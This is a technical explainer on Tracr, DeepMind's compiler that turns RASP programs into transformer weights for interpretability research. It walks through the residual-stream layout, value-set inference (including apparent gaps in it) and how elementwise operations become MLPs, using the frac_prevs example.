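# Tracr: compiling RASP programs into transformer weights

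## What Tracr does, and the transformer and RASP concepts it uses

Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program in a language named RASP into a full set of weights for a transformer, the neural network architecture behind GPT and most other language models. The resulting network carries out the program. Tracr calculates every weight from the program, the list of permitted input tokens and the maximum input length, without any training. Researchers at DeepMind released Tracr as open-source code in January 2023.

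Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr for interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Gradient descent gives a transformer weights that solve a task, but nobody wrote down the algorithm those weights implement. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct that algorithm, but researchers have no independent account of it to check the result against. *Tracr* proposes testing interpretability methods on compiled networks, whose algorithms the researcher knows beforehand. Its example is causal tracing, a technique for locating where a language model stores a piece of knowledge. No trusted procedure exists to confirm the location it finds in a real model, but in a compiled model the researcher decides where the information sits and can check whether the technique finds it. The researcher can also store the same information twice and see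 how that affects the result.

Circuits that people have worked out by hand from trained models could serve the same purpose and are more realistic, but working them out takes a lot of labour, and the resulting accounts can be wrong. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later work found that the original hypothesis about them needed amending even in small models without MLP layers. A compiled model avoids that doubt but is less realistic. Its internal variables are neatly separated, and a tool might succeed only because of that, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum bar. Failure is not quite conclusive either, since a tool might rely on a feature of real models that compiled ones lack.

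### Origin

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, predates Tracr. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) as an abstract model of what a transformer computes, much as finite automata are an abstract model of recurrent networks. They also discussed compiling RASP programs, but their tool produced only a layout showing how many layers and attention heads a program needs and what each head does. They described a full compilation to weights as "beyond the scope of this work".

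Weiss and colleagues tested the layouts by training ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes. The program that reverses a sequence needs two layers with one head each. Transformers of that size reached 99.9% accuracy on average, while those with one layer fewer reached 23.1%. The prediction was less tight for sorting, where removing a layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the reversing transformer they inspected, the second layer's head attended exactly as the program specifies. The first layer's head should have attended evenly to the whole input to compute its length, but it gave more weight to the last position. Because a trained transformer of the right size may still solve the task differently from the program, Tracr writes the weights directly.

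The January 2023 report on Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, had five authors. Sebastian Farquhar joined as a sixth for the revised version, which appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. By then, Conmy and colleagues had used Tracr as intended, to evaluate a method that automatically detects circuits in transformers.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of N tokens, which may be letters, words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers for each position. These vectors are the rows of an N × d matrix x, which is the network's state. Each row starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Attention and MLP layers then alternate, and each layer computes an update from x and adds it to x. After the last layer, an unembedding step computes the output from the rows. GPT models also rescale the vectors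 between layers (layer normalization), which the formulas below omit.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Because layers add to the stream, whatever one layer writes into a group of dimensions stays there until another layer removes it, and layers that write to different dimensions do not interfere with each other. Tracr relies on this property when it reserves a subspace, or separate block of dimensions, for each variable of the program.

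An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each row by itself:

```
MLP(x) = ReLU(x W₁) W₂
```

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The formula processes each row separately, so an MLP can transform the information at a position but cannot move information between positions.

Fetching is the task of the attention layers. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, and the textbook description of a head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues observed that these four matter only through two products, and Tracr adopts their view. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, where d_k is the number of dimensions of a query or key:

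```
W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_k          W_OV = W_V W_O

A       = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)
head(x) = A x W_OV
```

The product inside the softmax uses the QK matrix to compute an N by N table of scores. The higher the score at row i and column j, the more strongly position i reads from position j. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the rows of x, and the OV matrix, W_OV, determines which dimensions the head copies from and which it writes to. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads.

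An attention head can average over a chosen set of positions and effectively ignore the others if the chosen positions share a score far above the rest. Softmax turns scores of 1, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, but it turns scores of 100, 100 and 0 into weights of almost exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

A small head built by hand shows how the two matrices work together. Suppose that the residual stream has four dimensions and the input three positions, with these contents:

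| Position | constant | mark | number | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Let W_QK be zero except for a 100 in the row for "constant" and the column for "mark". The score for positions i and j is then 100 times the constant at i times the mark at j, which is 100 when j is 0 or 1 and 0 when j is 2. Every position therefore attends equally to the first two. Let W_OV be zero except for a 1 in the row for "number" and the column for "result". The head then averages 10 and 20, adds 15 to the "result" dimension at all three positions, and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. The values of the two non-zero entries follow directly from what the head has to do.

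GPT-type language models also apply a causal mask, which prevents each position from reading later ones. Tracr produces a GPT-like, decoder-only transformer but leaves the mask out by default, because RASP lets each position read both earlier and later ones. Users can switch causal attention on, but some programs then need changes.

### RASP by example

A RASP program builds new sequences out of old ones, always of the same length as the input. Each variable is an s-op (sequence operation) and holds one value per position. Strictly speaking an s-op is a function, which yields a sequence only once there is an input to apply it to. Two s-ops come with the language in Tracr's version:

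```
tokens("hello")  = [h, e, l, l, o]
indices("hello") = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]
```

An elementwise operation applies a function to the value at each position separately, and RASP allows any function. For example, on the input "hello", `3*indices` evaluates to [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] and `tokens == "l"` evaluates to [0, 0, 1, 1, 0], where 1 means true and 0 means false.

To combine values from different positions a program needs two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. The first takes two s-ops and a yes-or-no condition, the predicate, and produces a selector: an N by N table of 0s and 1s. The first s-op supplies the keys, one for each column, and the second supplies the queries, one for each row. A cell contains 1 if the predicate holds between its key and its query. Lindner and colleagues give the example `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` on the input "abc", where the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries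 are 1, 0, 2:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, only the key 0 is smaller than the query 1. The second row is empty because no key is smaller than the query 0. In the third row, the keys 0 and 1 are both smaller than the query 2.

`aggregate` takes such a table and an s-op and, for each row, averages the s-op's values at the selected positions. With this table and the values [10, 20, 30], the result is [10, 0, 15]. The first row selects only 10. The second selects nothing, so `aggregate` returns a default value, here 0. The third selects 10 and 20, which average to 15.

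A transformer can't directly reproduce that empty row, because softmax weights always sum to 1. If all the scores in a row are equal, the head gives every position equal weight, so the second position would receive the average of all three values, 20, instead of 0. To prevent this, every input to a compiled model starts with an extra beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which such a position can safely attend to.

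When a row selects exactly one position, there is nothing to average and `aggregate` copies the value. This makes it possible to move symbols as well as numbers. The reversing program in the documentation that DeepMind published with the code uses it as follows:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input 1, 2, 3, the length is 3, so `opp_index` evaluates to [2, 1, 0]. The first position therefore selects the last, the second selects itself, and the last selects the first, so the output is 3, 2, 1.

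Another operation, selector width, counts the 1s in each row of a selector. If each position selects every position that holds the same token, the widths for "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs in the word. Tracr's library computes `length` as the width of a selector that selects every position.

RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each cell of a selector must depend on only one key and one query, because an attention score depends on nothing else. Weiss and colleagues intended these restrictions. Without them, people could write programs that no transformer could carry out.

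### The running example: frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues explain their compiler with a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens up to and including the current one that are "x".

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input x a c x. The first line marks the occurrences of "x" and gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. In the second line both the keys and the queries are positions, and the predicate holds when the key is no greater than the query. Each position thus selects itself and everything before it. The third line averages the marks over the selected positions:

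| Position | Token | Row of prevs | Marks selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 1 1 0 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 1 1 1 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 1 1 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. Every position selects at least itself, so no row of `prevs` is empty and the program never uses the default value. The same program with "l" in place of "x" returns [0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5] on "hello".

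Other programs build on this small one. Weiss and colleagues used it to check whether parentheses balance, by taking the fraction of tokens so far that are opening parentheses and subtracting the fraction that are closing ones. DeepMind's (2022) library of RASP programs for Tracr gives the example `a()b(c))`, for which the differences are 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 0 and −1/8. The last value is negative because the string has an extra closing parenthesis.

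### From RASP operations to transformer parts

RASP's operations match the parts of a transformer closely enough to make a compiler feasible. `tokens` and `indices` correspond to the token and position embeddings. An elementwise operation corresponds to an MLP layer, since both act on each position separately. A selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern and so determines its QK matrix, and the `aggregate` that uses the selector determines the OV matrix. The first line of `frac_prevs` becomes an MLP, and the other two lines become one attention head, which averages the marks much as the hand-built head above averaged 10 and 20.

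RASP operations correspond only roughly to transformer components. RASP allows any elementwise function, but an MLP can in general only approximate one, and its accuracy depends on its size. Selector width needs both an attention head and an MLP. A RASP program's selector is a table of exact 0s and 1s, but softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so a compiled head needs large gaps between its scores to approximate the table.

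Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph of operations, then works out which values each s-op can take. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention component, expressed in Craft, an intermediate language for linear algebra on spaces with named dimensions. It then assigns these components to layers, joins their dimensions into a single residual stream, and converts the Craft model into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

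## How the program becomes a graph and each value gets its own subspace

The first two steps, tracing the program and inferring its values, determine how many dimensions of the residual stream each s-op occupies. This fixes most of the model's layout before Tracr computes any weights.

### Tracing the program

Lindner and colleagues embedded their version of RASP in Python, so Tracr has no program text to parse. Each RASP operation creates a Python object that refers to its inputs. For example, the line `is_x = (tokens == "x")` creates an object that contains the comparison with "x" and a reference to `tokens`. Of these objects, the user passes the compiler only the output, here `frac_prevs`, along with the vocabulary and the maximum input length.

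Tracr finds the rest of the program by walking backwards from the output, breadth first: it visits the operands of the output, then the operands of those operands, and so on. It makes one node for each expression and draws an arrow from each operand to the expression that uses it. For `frac_prevs` the walk goes as follows:

1. `frac_prevs` is an aggregate with two operands, the selector `prevs` and the s-op `is_x`. Both get a node and an arrow to `frac_prevs`.
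2. `prevs` uses `indices` twice, as its keys and as its queries. The graph allows only one arrow between two nodes, so Tracr draws one, but the expression stored at `prevs` still records both roles.
3. `is_x` has a single operand, `tokens`, which gets a node and an arrow to `is_x`.
4. `indices` and `tokens` have no operands. The walk ends there, and Tracr lists them as the graph's sources.

The result has five nodes and four arrows:

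```
tokens  --> is_x  --+
                    +--> frac_prevs
indices --> prevs --+
```

Lines that the output does not depend on never enter the graph, because the walk never reaches them. The program `3*indices` never mentions `tokens`, so its graph also has no `tokens` node. Tracr then stops with an error, because it looks up the vocabulary for the token embedding at that node.

Each later pass of the compiler adds information to the nodes. Tracing itself records an identifier and the RASP expression. The next pass adds the value set and the basis, which is the list of residual-stream dimensions that belong to the node. The pass after that adds a model block, meaning the MLP or attention head that will compute the node's values. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the process with the vocabulary {"x", "y"} and a maximum length of 3. With those settings, the rules in Tracr's code give these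 annotations:

| Node | Expression | Value set | Basis | Model block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | source | x, y | tokens:x, tokens:y | none |
| indices | source | 0, 1, 2 | indices:0, indices:1, indices:2 | none |
| is_x | Map of tokens | 0, 1 | is_x | MLP |
| prevs | select on indices | none | none | none of its own |
| frac_prevs | aggregate of is_x over prevs | 0, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | frac_prevs | attention head |

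`tokens` and `indices` need no block because the embeddings supply their values. The selector `prevs` has no value set or basis because it is a table, not a value at each position, and the residual stream never stores it. Its predicate goes into the QK matrix of the head that computes `frac_prevs`.

### Inferring the possible values

Tracr infers the value sets in order of dependency, so that it knows the sets of a node's operands before it reaches the node. Its code has one rule for each kind of s-op. In the table, L is the maximum input length, without the BOS token:

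| S-op | Inferred value set |
|---|---|
| tokens | the vocabulary |
| indices | 0, 1, ..., L − 1 |
| constant | the constant itself |
| selector width | 0, 1, ..., L |
| Map | the function's result for every value in the input's set |
| SequenceMap | the function's result for every pair of values from the two inputs' sets |
| categorical aggregate | the set of the s-op it aggregates |
| numerical aggregate | every value in the set of the s-op it aggregates, divided by each of 1, 2, ..., L |

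If a function fails on some value, Tracr logs a warning and leaves the result out. For 1/`tokens` with the vocabulary {0, 1, 2}, division by zero fails, so the inferred set is {1, 1/2}.

The rules require a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. These limits make the sets of values for `tokens` and `indices` finite, and every other rule turns finite sets into a finite set. Without a maximum length, the one-hot vectors for `indices` would need infinitely many dimensions, and the compiler would have to fill in attention scores for infinitely many pairs of positions. RASP itself has no such limits, and the three lines of `frac_prevs` describe the computation for inputs of any length. The compiled model covers only the vocabulary and length the user chose. It raises an error if the input contains an unknown token or is too long, and the user must recompile the program to extend the vocabulary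 or maximum length.

The inferred set can be larger than necessary, because Tracr applies a SequenceMap's function to every pair of input values, including pairs that never occur together. For example, the reversing program computes `opp_index = length - indices - 1`. With a maximum length of 5, Tracr infers 0 to 5 for `length` and 0 to 4 for `indices`, and therefore −5 to 4 for `opp_index`. But a position's index is always smaller than the length of the input, so the real values run only from 0 to 4, and five of the ten inferred values never occur. In a simpler case from one of DeepMind's tests, a program adds an s-op with the values 1 and 2 to itself. The sum can only be 2 or 4, but the expected inferred set in the test is {2, 3, 4}, because Tracr also pairs 1 with 2.

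Surplus values cost dimensions but do no other harm, since the corresponding dimensions simply stay at zero. A missing value is more serious.

### Values that the inference misses

The published code can miss values of a numerical aggregate, although Lindner and colleagues say that the inference always finds a superset of the values an s-op takes. With a maximum length of 3, the input x y x gives `frac_prevs` the values 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The rule for numerical aggregates divides each value of `is_x`, 0 or 1, by 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 but not 2/3.

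The rule allows for different numbers of selected positions but overlooks that several of them can hold a 1. An average of zeros and ones over n positions can be any fraction k/n with k from 0 to n, while the rule considers only k = 0 and k = 1. The shortfall grows with the maximum length:

| Maximum length | Inferred values | Possible values | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2/3 |
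| 4 | 5 | 7 | 2/3, 3/4 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 2/5, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 22 values |

These counts are calculated from the rule in the code. DeepMind's test of the rule passes because it uses a maximum length of 2, the longest for which no values are missing. In a comment beside the rule, the developers acknowledge that it does not work for averages of arbitrary values, but say that most of their examples average only binary values. The table shows that the rule is incomplete for binary values too. Adding every fraction k/n to the set would fix the binary case.

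The same rule has two smaller gaps. One is that it can omit the default value. For example, averaging a constant 1 tests whether a selector picks anything, giving 1 where it does and the default, 0, where it doesn't. At a maximum length of 3, Tracr infers the possible values as {1, 1/2, 1/3}, which includes two values that never occur and leaves out 0.

The other concerns the check that should restrict numerical aggregates to binary values. Tracr drops the fractional part of each value before comparing it with 0 and 1, so a program that averages 10, 20 and 30 fails to compile, but one that averages the output of `frac_prevs` a second time passes. The inferred set is then wrong again. For example, the average of 1 and 1/2 is 3/4, and no value in the set of `frac_prevs` gives 3/4 when divided by a whole number.

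The compiled `frac_prevs` still correctly outputs 2/3, because a numerical s-op occupies one dimension whatever its value set contains, and the attention head calculates the average directly from the marks. Problems can arise when a later operation uses the result, because Tracr builds an MLP with a numerical input from the values in that input's value set. The omission also carries over to the value sets of later nodes. For example, if a program uses a Map to convert `frac_prevs` to a categorical s-op for use as a key in a `select`, the new s-op inherits the incomplete set and has no dimension for 2/3.

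### Categorical and numerical encodings

The value set matters most for s-ops with a categorical encoding, which is the default. This encoding has one dimension for each value in the set, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical encoding has a single dimension, which holds the value itself. If `indices` can be 0, 1 or 2, the categorical encoding of 1 is (0, 1, 0), whereas a numerical encoding would be just 1. The programmer chooses the encoding by annotating the s-op, but `tokens` and `indices` must be categorical.

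Whether an s-op should be categorical or numerical often depends on how the program uses it. Averaging different values requires the numerical encoding. For example, if a head averages two positions where `is_x` is 0 and 1, the numerical encoding gives 1/2, the correct mean. With the categorical encoding, the head averages (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets (1/2, 1/2), which is not the one-hot vector of any value. A categorical aggregate can still copy a value from one position to another.

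Keys and queries must be categorical. An attention score is the query vector times the QK matrix times the key vector. If both vectors are one-hot, the product is a single entry of the matrix, so the compiler can give every pair of values whatever score the predicate requires. If the query a and the key b each occupied a single dimension, a single matrix entry w would connect them, and the score would be w × a × b. No choice of w makes that score 1 whenever a and b are equal and 0 whenever they differ.

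An `aggregate` must have the same encoding as the s-op it reads, so the programmer has to mark `is_x` as numerical, even though it has only two values and a categorical version would need only one extra dimension. If a program needs the same information in both encodings, the programmer has to add a Map that converts it.

The encodings also differ in how they represent a missing value. If a row of a selector is empty, a categorical aggregate returns RASP's null value, None, which Tracr stores as a vector of zeros. The vector for any other value contains a 1, so later operations can be built to distinguish it from None. A numerical aggregate returns 0 for an empty row, which is indistinguishable from an actual average of 0.

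Lindner and colleagues note that a categorical encoding generally uses more dimensions than a numerical one and often needs an extra decoding step. In the reversing program, `opp_index` must be categorical because `select` uses it as a query. By the rules above it has 2L inferred values, so at a maximum length of 100 it needs 200 dimensions, 100 of them for values that never occur. A numerical encoding would need one dimension.

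### Craft and its named dimensions

Craft, Tracr's intermediate language, labels every dimension. In an ordinary weight matrix, rows and columns are only numbered, so a programmer assembling a transformer by hand would have to remember that, say, dimension 7 stands for "position 2". A categorical dimension in Craft has a name and a value, such as `tokens:x` or `indices:2`, while a numerical dimension has only a name, such as `is_x`.

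The compiler can then define a matrix by specifying which named dimensions map to which. For the OV matrix of the head in `frac_prevs`, it specifies that `is_x` maps to `frac_prevs`, and Craft finds the corresponding matrix entry. Craft also compares vectors by dimension name rather than order, so the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 in dimensions a, b, c, d are the same vector as 2, 4, 1, 3 in dimensions b, d, a, c. If a vector contains a dimension that a function does not expect, Craft raises an error, which catches many wiring mistakes before the model is built.

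Named dimensions also make it easy to combine the components. Each component needs only the dimensions that it reads and writes. For example, the MLP for `is_x` reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`. Tracr builds the residual stream by combining the spaces of all the components. Lindner and colleagues call the result a direct sum, in which the dimensions of the separate spaces add up, so two dimensions for `tokens` and three for `indices` make five. In the code, Tracr merges dimensions that have the same name. Otherwise, `is_x` would appear twice, once as the output of the MLP and once as an input of the attention head, and the head could not read the MLP's output.

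Different s-ops have different names, so their subspaces are orthogonal and the components that write to them do not interfere. Tracr can therefore translate each node independently of the rest of the program.

Two dimensions of the stream don't represent any RASP variable. One of them, `one`, contains 1 at every position, like the "constant" column in the hand-built head of the previous section. The MLP formula ReLU(x W₁) W₂ has no term for adding a constant, but a weight on `one` has the same effect. For instance, to compute 3a − 1, the compiler puts a weight of 3 on the dimension that holds a and a weight of −1 on `one`.

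The other is `tokens:bos`, which contains 1 at the BOS token and 0 at every other position. Attention heads can use it to recognise the BOS token and attend to it when a selector picks nothing. Tracr reports an error if the user's vocabulary contains the BOS token. The BOS position has no index, so the first real token keeps index 0, as in the RASP program.

### The 14 dimensions of frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues' compiled `frac_prevs` program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and the other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. They name six of the twelve in their text: `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos` and `one`.

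The other six must include the dimensions for `indices`. If all six were positions, the maximum length would be 6. The published code suggests a different split, since it also adds a padding token to the vocabulary, which users can append to short inputs to bring them up to a fixed length. With one dimension for padding, five remain for positions, and the maximum length is 5:

| Group | Dimensions | Number |
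|---|---|---|
| vocabulary | tokens:a, tokens:b, tokens:c, tokens:x | 4 |
| special tokens | tokens:bos, padding | 2 |
| positions | indices:0 to indices:4 | 5 |
| constant | one | 1 |
| computed by the program | is_x, frac_prevs | 2 |

On this count, a `frac_prevs` model for V tokens and a maximum length L has V + L + 5 dimensions. The model's size depends almost entirely on how Tracr encodes the input: with 100 tokens and a maximum length of 50, it would have 155 dimensions, and the program's own results would still occupy only two of them.

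For the input x a c x, the residual stream is a table of five positions by 14 dimensions. At the end of the computation it has these non-zero entries:

| Position | Dimensions set to 1 by the embeddings | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | tokens:bos, one | 0 | 0 |
| x | tokens:x, indices:0, one | 1 | 1 |
| a | tokens:a, indices:1, one | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | tokens:c, indices:2, one | 0 | 1/3 |
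| x | tokens:x, indices:3, one | 1 | 1/2 |

The embeddings set 14 of the 70 entries. The MLP then writes two ones into the `is_x` column, and the attention head writes the four fractions into the last column, which brings the total to 20 non-zero entries. Because every dimension has a label, a reader can follow the whole computation by looking at which entries change.

### Why every subspace lasts through all the layers

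Tracr reserves the dimensions of an s-op in every layer, even if the program uses the s-op only briefly. In `frac_prevs`, only the MLP reads the four vocabulary dimensions, which are unused after it computes `is_x`. The attention head is the last component to read `indices` and `is_x`. The `frac_prevs` dimension stays at zero until the head writes to it. The model reads its output from that dimension alone, and the other 13 contain leftover values or zeros.

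A compiler for ordinary processors would reuse this space. When a program no longer needs a variable, such a compiler reuses its register, one of the processor's few fast storage slots, for a new variable. Writing to a register erases its old content, but transformer layers can only add to the residual stream. Before `frac_prevs` could use the dimension of `is_x`, some component would have to subtract the old values. That is possible in principle, but Tracr would have to work out when each s-op is last read and add weights to clear it.

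Tracr avoids that work by not reusing dimensions, which also makes its models easier to interpret. Each dimension has the same meaning in every layer, so an s-op's value can still be read at the end of the computation. However, the residual stream is wide and mostly empty, and it grows with every s-op in the program. Each categorical s-op adds one dimension for each of its inferred values, including values that never occur.

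Lindner and colleagues list these separate subspaces as a limitation, since trained models use a more compressed representation and probably reuse dimensions for several features. They propose learned compression as a remedy. A researcher who only wants a harder test for an interpretability tool could instead rotate the basis, as they also suggest. This spreads each variable over many dimensions, but it keeps the subspaces orthogonal and does not narrow the residual stream.

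## How elementwise operations become MLPs

Once Tracr has determined the value set and dimensions of every s-op, it can translate each elementwise operation into an MLP, ReLU(x W₁) W₂. The entries of the intermediate vector ReLU(x W₁) are the MLP's hidden units. Each column of W₁ determines what one hidden unit reads from the residual stream, and the matching row of W₂ determines what it writes back.

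The way Tracr fills in the two matrices depends on the number of inputs and on the encodings:

| Inputs | Output | Method |
|---|---|---|
| one categorical | categorical | lookup table |
| two categorical | categorical | one hidden unit for each pair of values, then a table |
| one categorical | numerical | table of numbers |
| one numerical | numerical or categorical | sum of steps |
| two numerical | numerical | weighted sum |

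### One categorical input: a lookup table

An MLP with a categorical input and output works as a lookup table, as Lindner and colleagues put it. W₁ has a row for each input value and a column for each output value, with a 1 wherever the function maps the row's value to the column's value. For x + 1 on the values 0, 1 and 2, the matrix is:

| | output:1 | output:2 | output:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| input:0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
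| input:1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| input:2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The categorical encoding of 1 is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by the matrix picks out the second row, which is again (0, 1, 0), but the second dimension now stands for the value 2. The numbers form an identity matrix because x + 1 keeps the values in order, so only the labels show that the MLP does anything. A function that merges values gives a different picture. For the larger of x and 1, the inputs 0 and 1 both have their 1 in the column for output 1:

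| | output:1 | output:2 |
|---|---|---|
| input:0 | 1 | 0 |
| input:1 | 1 | 0 |
| input:2 | 0 | 1 |

DeepMind's code stores the whole lookup table in W₁ and uses W₂ only to copy the hidden units to the output dimensions. The ReLU between them changes nothing, since every entry is 0 or 1.

Tracr stores the null value None as a vector of zeros. Multiplying this vector by any matrix gives zeros, so this MLP turns None into None whatever the function is. The code also uses a row of zeros when the function's result is not among the output dimensions, so such an input produces None.

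### Two categorical inputs: a logical "and"

A function of two inputs needs to know which pair of values is present, and neither input shows that alone. Tracr therefore gives the MLP one hidden unit for every pair. If x_i is the dimension for the first input's value i, and y_j the dimension for the second input's value j, the unit for the pair is:

```
hidden_ij = ReLU(x_i + y_j − 1)
```

The sum x_i + y_j is 2 if both values are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. A weight of −1 on the constant dimension `one` subtracts 1 from this sum, giving 1, 0 or −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 only if both values are present, which is a logical "and".

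W₂ then contains the lookup table, with a row for each pair. Take the sum of two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and suppose that the first is 1 and the second is 0:

| Pair | x_i | y_j | x_i + y_j − 1 | After ReLU | Output dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | sum:0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | sum:1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | sum:1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | sum:2 |

Only the unit for the pair 1, 0 is active, and it writes a 1 to `sum:1`. Without the ReLU, the −1 in the second row would also reach `sum:1` and cancel the correct answer.

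The number of hidden units is the product of the sizes of the two value sets, so two inputs with 10 values each need 100 hidden units. W₁ then has 21 input dimensions, 10 for each input and one for the constant, and 300 non-zero entries, three for each hidden unit. If the function is addition on the values 0 to 9, there are 19 possible sums, so W₂ is a 100 × 19 matrix with a single 1 in each row.

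Pairs of values that never occur together in a real input also take up hidden units. In the reversing program, subtracting `indices` from `length` takes 5 × 6 = 30 hidden units at a maximum length of 5, and 100 × 101 = 10,100 at a maximum length of 100. About half of these units are for pairs that never occur, so they always stay at 0.

The two inputs must occupy different dimensions. If a program passes the same categorical s-op twice, the code raises an error with a message recommending a Map instead. A Map can express the same computation because a function of x and x is a function of x alone.

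### From a category to a number: is_x

The first line of `frac_prevs` turns a categorical token into a numerical mark, 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else. Its output has a single dimension, so W₁ has a single column, which lists the function's value for each token:

| | is_x |
|---|---|
| tokens:a | 0 |
| tokens:b | 0 |
| tokens:c | 0 |
| tokens:x | 1 |

W₂ is the number 1. For the token "x", the single hidden unit is ReLU(1) = 1, so the MLP adds 1 to `is_x`. For "a", it adds 0. The BOS token has no row in the table, so `is_x` stays at 0 there too.

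The table can hold any numbers, but the MLP replaces negative ones with 0. This function puts the table in W₁ and the copying in W₂, and Craft's MLP applies the ReLU between them. For x − 1 on the values 0, 1 and 2, the table contains −1, 0 and 1, but the outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The developers' comment above the function describes the reverse arrangement, in which the hidden layer copies the input and the output layer contains the table. Negative values would survive in that arrangement because no ReLU follows W₂.

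Judging from the source code, Tracr replaces negative outputs with 0 whenever a Map goes from a categorical to a numerical s-op. This has not been confirmed by running the compiler. DeepMind's tests of the function would not reveal the problem because the four results they check are all positive (2, 4, 1/2 and 1/4).

A program that marks opening parentheses with 1 and closing ones with −1 would instead give every closing parenthesis 0. If the program averages these marks, the compiler rejects it anyway, because its check on numerical aggregates allows only 0 and 1. The clipping is more dangerous in programs that output the number directly or pass it to another elementwise operation, because the check does not apply there. A programmer can avoid the clipping by marking the two kinds of parenthesis in separate s-ops, each with zeros and ones, and subtracting one from the other. A simple fix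 to the compiler would be to move the table to W₂, which preserves negative values but requires one hidden unit for each input value.

### Numerical inputs: building a function from steps

A numerical input occupies one dimension, so there is no separate row to store the answer for each value. W₁ cannot square a number, for instance, because it can only multiply the number by fixed weights. Tracr instead builds an MLP that detects which of the inferred values the number has reached and adjusts the output for each one.

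The building block is a step, a function that is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. A ReLU network cannot produce a vertical jump, because, as Huybrechs (2025) explains in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, such networks represent continuous functions made of linear pieces. It can, however, produce a very steep ramp from two hidden units. With a threshold t and a large number E, one such pair is:

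```
step(x) = ReLU(E(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(E(x − t))
```

There are three cases:

1. If x is at most t − 1/E, neither expression inside a ReLU is positive. Both units are 0, and so is the step.
2. If x lies between t − 1/E and t, only the first unit is positive. The step equals E(x − t) + 1, which rises from 0 to 1.
3. If x is at least t, the units are E(x − t) + 1 and E(x − t). Their difference is exactly 1, however large x is.

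The ramp gets narrower as E increases, and at E = 100 it is 0.01 wide. The products of E and t don't depend on the input, so they become weights on the dimension `one`.

Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the inferred input values in ascending order. With a step between each pair of neighbours, the MLP can compute any function f on these values:

```
output = f(v₀) + Σₖ (f(vₖ) − f(vₖ₋₁)) × stepₖ(x)
```

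The output starts at f(v₀). Each step that x has passed adds the difference between one function value and the next, so the total is f(x). W₂ contains these differences, with a plus sign for the first unit of each pair and a minus sign for the second.

One of DeepMind's tests squares a number from the set −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3. The exact place of each step does not matter as long as its ramp lies between the two neighbouring values. With thresholds halfway between them, the calculation for x = 2 is:

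| Threshold | Change in the square | Step at x = 2 | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 4 |
| −1.5 | from 4 to 1: −3 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | from 1 to 0: −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | from 0 to 1: +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | from 1 to 4: +3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | from 4 to 9: +5 | 0 | 4 |

The result is 4, which is correct. For x = −2, every step is 0, so the output stays at the starting value, which is also 4. In this form, a set of n values needs 2(n − 1) hidden units for the steps and one for the starting value, so the six values here need 11.

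This MLP can output negative results because the function's values enter through W₂, after the ReLU. DeepMind's tests check that cubing −2 gives −8.

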